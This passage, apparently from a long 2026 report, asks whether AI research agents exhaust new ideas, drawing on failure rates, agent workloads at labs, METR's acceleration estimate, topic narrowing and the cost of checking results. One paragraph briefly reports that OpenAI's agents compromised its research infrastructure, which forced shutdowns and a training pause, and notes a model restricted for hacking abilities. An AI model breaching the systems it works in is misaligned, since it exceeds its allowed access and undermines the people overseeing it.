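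None of this shows that agents can make discoveries that people never could. The Navier–Stokes proof is perhaps the best candidate, but Alpöge and Buckmaster's work suggests that people were close to it. Whether people would eventually have found a result may not matter much for the pace of research. A proof they would have found in 2060 is practically as valuable as one they would never have found, and in both cases agents could still reach new results in a field that looked exhausted to its experts.

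### Failures that nobody reports

Success stories can make agents look far more productive than they are. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao, who said in a 2026 lecture, "Successes are announced and failures are not." The announcements also tend to leave out the cost of the failures, how much people helped and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents its ten results from August as a selection. Willison (2026) notes that each reportedly cost less than $2,000, but that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it had tried 1,000 problems at that price, each result would have cost $200,000 with the failures included. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged failed attempts on other major problems but did not say how many, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra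 Model Made 10 Math Advances*.

In a few cases, the number of attempts is known. Tsoukalas and colleagues, for example, ran an agent on all 353 Erdős problem statements that volunteers had translated into Lean by then.

| Effort | Attempted | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's autoresearch | about 700 changes | about 20 | 3% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent | 353 statements | 9 | 3% |
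| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt per problem | 68 conjectures | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 problems | 372 groups of results | 9% |

The similar rates in the first three rows are a coincidence, since the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. The last figure is approximate because a group can contain several results and OpenAI published only those it judged significant. Still, agents fail at the great majority of what they try, even when their successes are impressive. These failures may not matter if attempts are cheap and Lean can reject the failed ones automatically.

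People's failures go unreported too. The NanoGPT contestants whom METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and one recalled spending about 20 hours on failed ideas around a single contribution. No one knows how many mathematicians have given up on each Erdős problem or how many hours they spent on it, so it is impossible to say whether agents succeed less often than people on the same problems.

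Choosing the list of problems in advance removes much of this uncertainty about the agents, if the laboratory reports every attempt. Epoch AI did so for Astra. For OpenAI's stronger model, the public record shows which of Bloom's 68 problems it solved, but not how many attempts it made on those still open.

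## The pace of laboratories and the breadth of science since agents came into use

Companies that build AI models use them for research more heavily than almost anyone else. If research productivity at these companies is falling, their models should be improving less than the growth in research effort would suggest. Improvement and effort are hard to compare because the companies publish only some of the figures and often rate themselves.

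### The work that agents now do

Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and Claude still works under human supervision when it leads a task. Naam notes that Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the tasks in Anthropic's data but completed none of them autonomously.

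By OpenAI's measure of how long its agents run, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday in mid-August, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher. Before June, the ratio was below one. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, now runs more than $600 worth of agent work a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. The share of OpenAI's research computing that runs coding agents rose 100-fold, which was possible only because it started below 1 per cent, so a rise that large cannot happen again.

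These hours add an unknown amount to research effort, because nobody has measured what an hour of agent time is worth. The table uses OpenAI's ratios and counts one human workday as one unit of labour.

| Assumed value of an agent-workday | Labour before June | Labour in mid-August | Minimum increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 human workday | under 2 | 4.1 | 2.05-fold |
| 0.5 | under 1.5 | 2.55 | 1.7-fold |
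| 0.1 | under 1.1 | 1.31 | 1.2-fold |

If a day of an agent's work is worth only a tenth of a day of a person's, the apparent surge in research effort is an increase of about a fifth.

Agents also seem to do little of the work that depletion makes harder, which is choosing where to look for new ideas. Between January and August, OpenAI's researchers gave agents more of every kind of research work, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of what agents did. Attendance has dropped at the office hours that several teams held for colleagues whose experiments had run into trouble, and one team has stopped holding them. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) finds that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda. It adds that companies do not systematically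 report how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. That figure would be better evidence about depletion than any count of hours.

### How much faster the models improve

Public models show little sign of a surge in progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024. Its rate of increase roughly doubled in early 2024, as *METR Time Horizons* points out, but agents did very little research then, so a doubling can have other causes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development.

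In August, Anthropic reported that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report, which gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible.

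The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the range of estimates:

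| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's version of the capabilities index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The earlier period begins after the index's growth had sped up in early 2024, so this acceleration is in addition to that one. The estimate for all developers is lower, possibly because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. METR also considers it possible that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

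Unreleased models explain part of the difference between the steady public record and METR's conclusion. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. As thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the internal models contradict the argument that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. One can still make that argument using only public models. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

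METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. This is close to Anthropic's August statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The company and METR therefore disagree less than the headlines suggest.

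Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The people who saw the evidence do not seem to have been looking for a large effect, since thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

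### Whether ideas are becoming scarce

The doubled pace at Anthropic is evidence against a severe depletion of ideas in AI research, at least so far. If ideas had become harder to find as quickly as agents added effort, progress would not have accelerated. METR also saw no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would take effect within 12 months. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's caveat that its view changed during the assessment and that it may have missed some bottlenecks.

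Research productivity can fall even as progress speeds up, if effort grows faster than progress. Anthropic's employees report gains that would imply a steep fall. In informal polls and interviews, those using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

A shortage of computing power, rather than sharply diminishing returns, could explain why a 12-fold gain in productivity accompanied only a twofold gain in pace. Under the Cobb–Douglas assumption, with labour as a third of research effort, making labour 12 times as productive multiplies effort by 12^(1/3), or about 2.3. A sixfold gain multiplies it by 1.8. Both results are close to METR's estimate without any depletion or duplication. The employees may also be overrating themselves, which would narrow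 the gap further.

Delays also complicate the comparison. An agent's idea does not improve any public model until the company has tested it, trained a model with it and released that model. If this process took six months and agents had doubled the pace of research in June, the public record would show no change until December.

OpenAI's safety pauses were another reason progress did not track research effort. After discovering in July that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down part of its training system and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning fell sharply, although agents remained available for other work.

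On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking abilities. In the training OpenAI analysed, the computing power that researchers used for Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent over the following week, while use for other models rose by 17 per cent and offset about 85 per cent of the drop. These figures imply that total use fell by only about 2 per cent. Because researchers moved their work to other models, the restriction did not provide a natural experiment in what happens when research effort drops. Progress on the strongest model could still slow down, but for reasons unrelated to the supply of ideas.

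Depletion may well affect all these data, since research productivity probably has fallen. But computing limits, delays, pauses and inflated self-reports would each produce a similar gap, and the published figures are too coarse to separate these causes. A doubled pace also doesn't show that AI progress has become self-sustaining. That depends on how much each further improvement adds to research, which Cunningham and colleagues estimated at 9 per cent per index point, below the threshold of about 15 per cent.

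### Research tasks that agents finish alone

In OpenAI's records of tasks that researchers gave to agents, over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person 4–8 hours still needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded, leaving out cases where the outcome was unclear.

Naam points out that even on tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes, agents succeeded without help only 86 per cent of the time. He argues that fully autonomous research would require an AI system to complete a great many tasks in sequence over weeks or months, and he sees no sign in OpenAI's data that this is close. The agents' horizon at 80 per cent success was 15 minutes. Naam notes that *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, forecast a horizon of about 11 hours by July 2026, which is 44 times as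 long.

Errors on short tasks could add up quickly over longer ones. If a four-hour task were a chain of sixteen 15-minute tasks and one failure ruined the whole chain, agents would finish only about 9 per cent of such tasks without help. The real figure is probably higher, because agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes. OpenAI also found that success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty.

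Agents may also need less human help than appears from the data, since a researcher might give a hint to save time when the agent would eventually have succeeded without it. Naam's reading still fits an important part of METR's account, its understanding that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

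### Whether AI narrows science

In science outside the AI companies, where the extra effort goes matters as well as how much of it there is. If AI leads researchers to crowd into the same areas, they will use up the easy discoveries there sooner and leave other areas untouched.

The largest study of AI's effect on the pace and breadth of science is by Hao, Xu, Li and Evans (*Nature*, 2026) and covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. According to the summary in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026), researchers who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers and receive 4.84 times as many citations. But AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study by 4.63 per cent and reduces engagement between scientists by 22 per cent. Work that uses AI moves towards areas with the most data.

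The number of papers affects depletion far more than the loss of topics does. If the same number of papers covered 4.63 per cent fewer topics, each topic would receive about 5 per cent more papers. If output also tripled, each topic would receive more than three times as many. Total output has not tripled. The 3.02 figure comes from comparing researchers who use AI with those who don't, and more productive researchers may be quicker to adopt it. Castellacci and colleagues cite another study, of 2.1 million preprints, in which the gain from using language models ranged from 24 to 89 per cent, depending on the field and the author's background.

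The drop in engagement may be the more worrying result. Scientists who work on similar topics without building on each other's papers are more likely to duplicate work, which lowers λ in the research equation. Because research is moving towards areas with more data, fields with large datasets could run short of easy discoveries while fields with little data still have plenty, though current AI tools may not be able to find them.

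This study covers scientists who use AI tools, and people still choose most of their topics. Tang and Yang instead studied agents that choose their own topics. They gave five kinds of agent, running on five language models, small sets of related papers and asked for new research ideas. The agents produced 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power.

To compare these ideas with human papers, Tang and Yang converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the distance between the lists, which is close to zero for texts with nearly the same meaning. Within a research area, the average distance was 0.554 between two AI ideas and 0.599 between two human papers, so the agents' ideas were 7.5 per cent less spread out. The same pattern appeared in every field except mathematics. The agents' ideas were also closer to the papers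 they started from, at an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of those starting papers.

The second comparison is partly unfair to the agents. They received five papers as a common starting point, and Tang and Yang measured distance from the average of all five. A human paper needed to cite only one of them, so it could be about something quite different from the other four. The first comparison may have a milder version of this problem, because an idea that draws on five papers tends to fall between them.

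About 90 per cent of the agents' ideas included a method that was absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5 per cent included a new research question. The agents' ideas covered 28.5 per cent of the topics that became most common in the following year, while human follow-up papers covered 36.5 per cent.

Nobody has cited these ideas, so Tang and Yang estimated their likely impact from the citations of the 20 most similar human papers. The agents' ideas scored 21 per cent lower than human follow-up work. The score is weak evidence about any particular idea, because when Tang and Yang tested the method on human papers, the correlation between a paper's own citations and those of similar papers was only 0.155. Popular topics also attract more citations, so a higher score would not necessarily mean that agents had found neglected ones.

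### Whether better prompts or a mix of models would help

Asking agents to be original does not seem to be enough, because all the agents in the study by Tang and Yang already had such instructions. One of them, Agent Laboratory, had to produce ideas that were "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Its ideas moved furthest from the starting papers, but they also clustered most tightly:

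| Source of the ideas | Spread among ideas | Distance from the starting papers |
|---|---|---|
| Single request, no literature search | 0.546 | 0.265 |
| AI Scientist | 0.548 | 0.320 |
| ResearchAgent | 0.570 | 0.313 |
| Co-Scientist | 0.563 | 0.328 |
| Agent Laboratory | 0.541 | 0.382 |
| Human papers | 0.599 | 0.410 |

The instruction apparently pushed the agents away from existing work, but in similar directions. A thousand agents that try to be unusual could still produce similar work if they share the same idea of what is unusual.

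Using a mix of models makes the ideas somewhat more varied. Two ideas from different models were on average 0.570 apart, compared with about 0.55 for two from the same model, which closes about two-fifths of the gap to human papers. Using different kinds of agent helps by a similar amount.

Models from different companies resemble each other partly because they learn from much the same text. Castellacci and colleagues cite a study that found leading models from four companies tended to make the same mistakes in chemistry and physics, with correlations above 0.8. The study attributed this to shared training data, not the models' designs. If this is right, a laboratory would gain little variety by buying models from several companies.

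Stronger models may not fix the problem. GPT-5.4 was the only model in Tang and Yang's study whose ideas matched human papers on estimated citations, but its ideas were also the least spread out. It may have been better than the others at recognising promising areas but less likely to move beyond them. One model isn't enough to establish a trend, and the other four were small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The strongest models of late 2026 might behave differently.

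Giving agents different information looks more promising than asking them for different ideas. The agents that could search the literature all moved further from the starting papers than the one that could not. A laboratory could give each group of agents different papers, data or questions, or have the groups keep a shared record of the directions each has taken. People could also choose the questions and leave the methods to agents, which would suit the strengths Tang and Yang found, but agents could not then open new fields by themselves.

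### Results that people have to check

Even if agents produce varied and useful ideas, someone has to check which are right. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Sergey Gusev and David Bernal Neira of Purdue University describe giving agents only a topic or a field and telling them to make progress. Within weeks, the agents wrote research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they do not know how much of the rest is correct or new.

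A researcher who takes 30 hours to produce a result and another 10 to check it completes one result in a 40-hour week. If agents take over production entirely, the researcher can check four results a week, so the gain is at most fourfold, however many agents there are. If only half of the agents' results are correct, each valid one takes 20 hours of checking and the gain is twofold. If only a quarter are correct, the researcher gets one valid result a week, the same as without agents.

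Because people have to check agents' results, the depletion of good ideas hinders research by agents more than their low price suggests. As good ideas get rarer, a smaller share of attempts succeeds, and people have to examine more failures for each discovery. Adding more agents doesn't reduce the hours of checking needed per discovery.

So far, the burden of checking AI output looks moderate in everyday research. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Of those who save time with AI, 54 per cent spend no more than a quarter of the saved time on this checking. But these scientists mostly decide how much work to give AI, and a laboratory that runs agents continuously would probably face a larger backlog of unchecked output. According to The Decoder, human code review has already become the new bottleneck in programming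 at Anthropic.

Scientific journals are also struggling to keep up. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of 2.5 million medical and biological papers that found one fabricated reference per 277 papers in early 2026, up from one per 2,828 in 2023. They also report that complex writing used to be a sign of a better paper but has tended to accompany weaker ones since language models spread, so reviewers can no longer use it as a shortcut for judging quality.

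Programs can check Lean proofs and time speed contests, but no program can tell whether a new drug works or whether a theory of how cells age is right. AI reviewers might eventually be able to judge such results, but they may overlook the same errors as the agents they review if both come from the same models.
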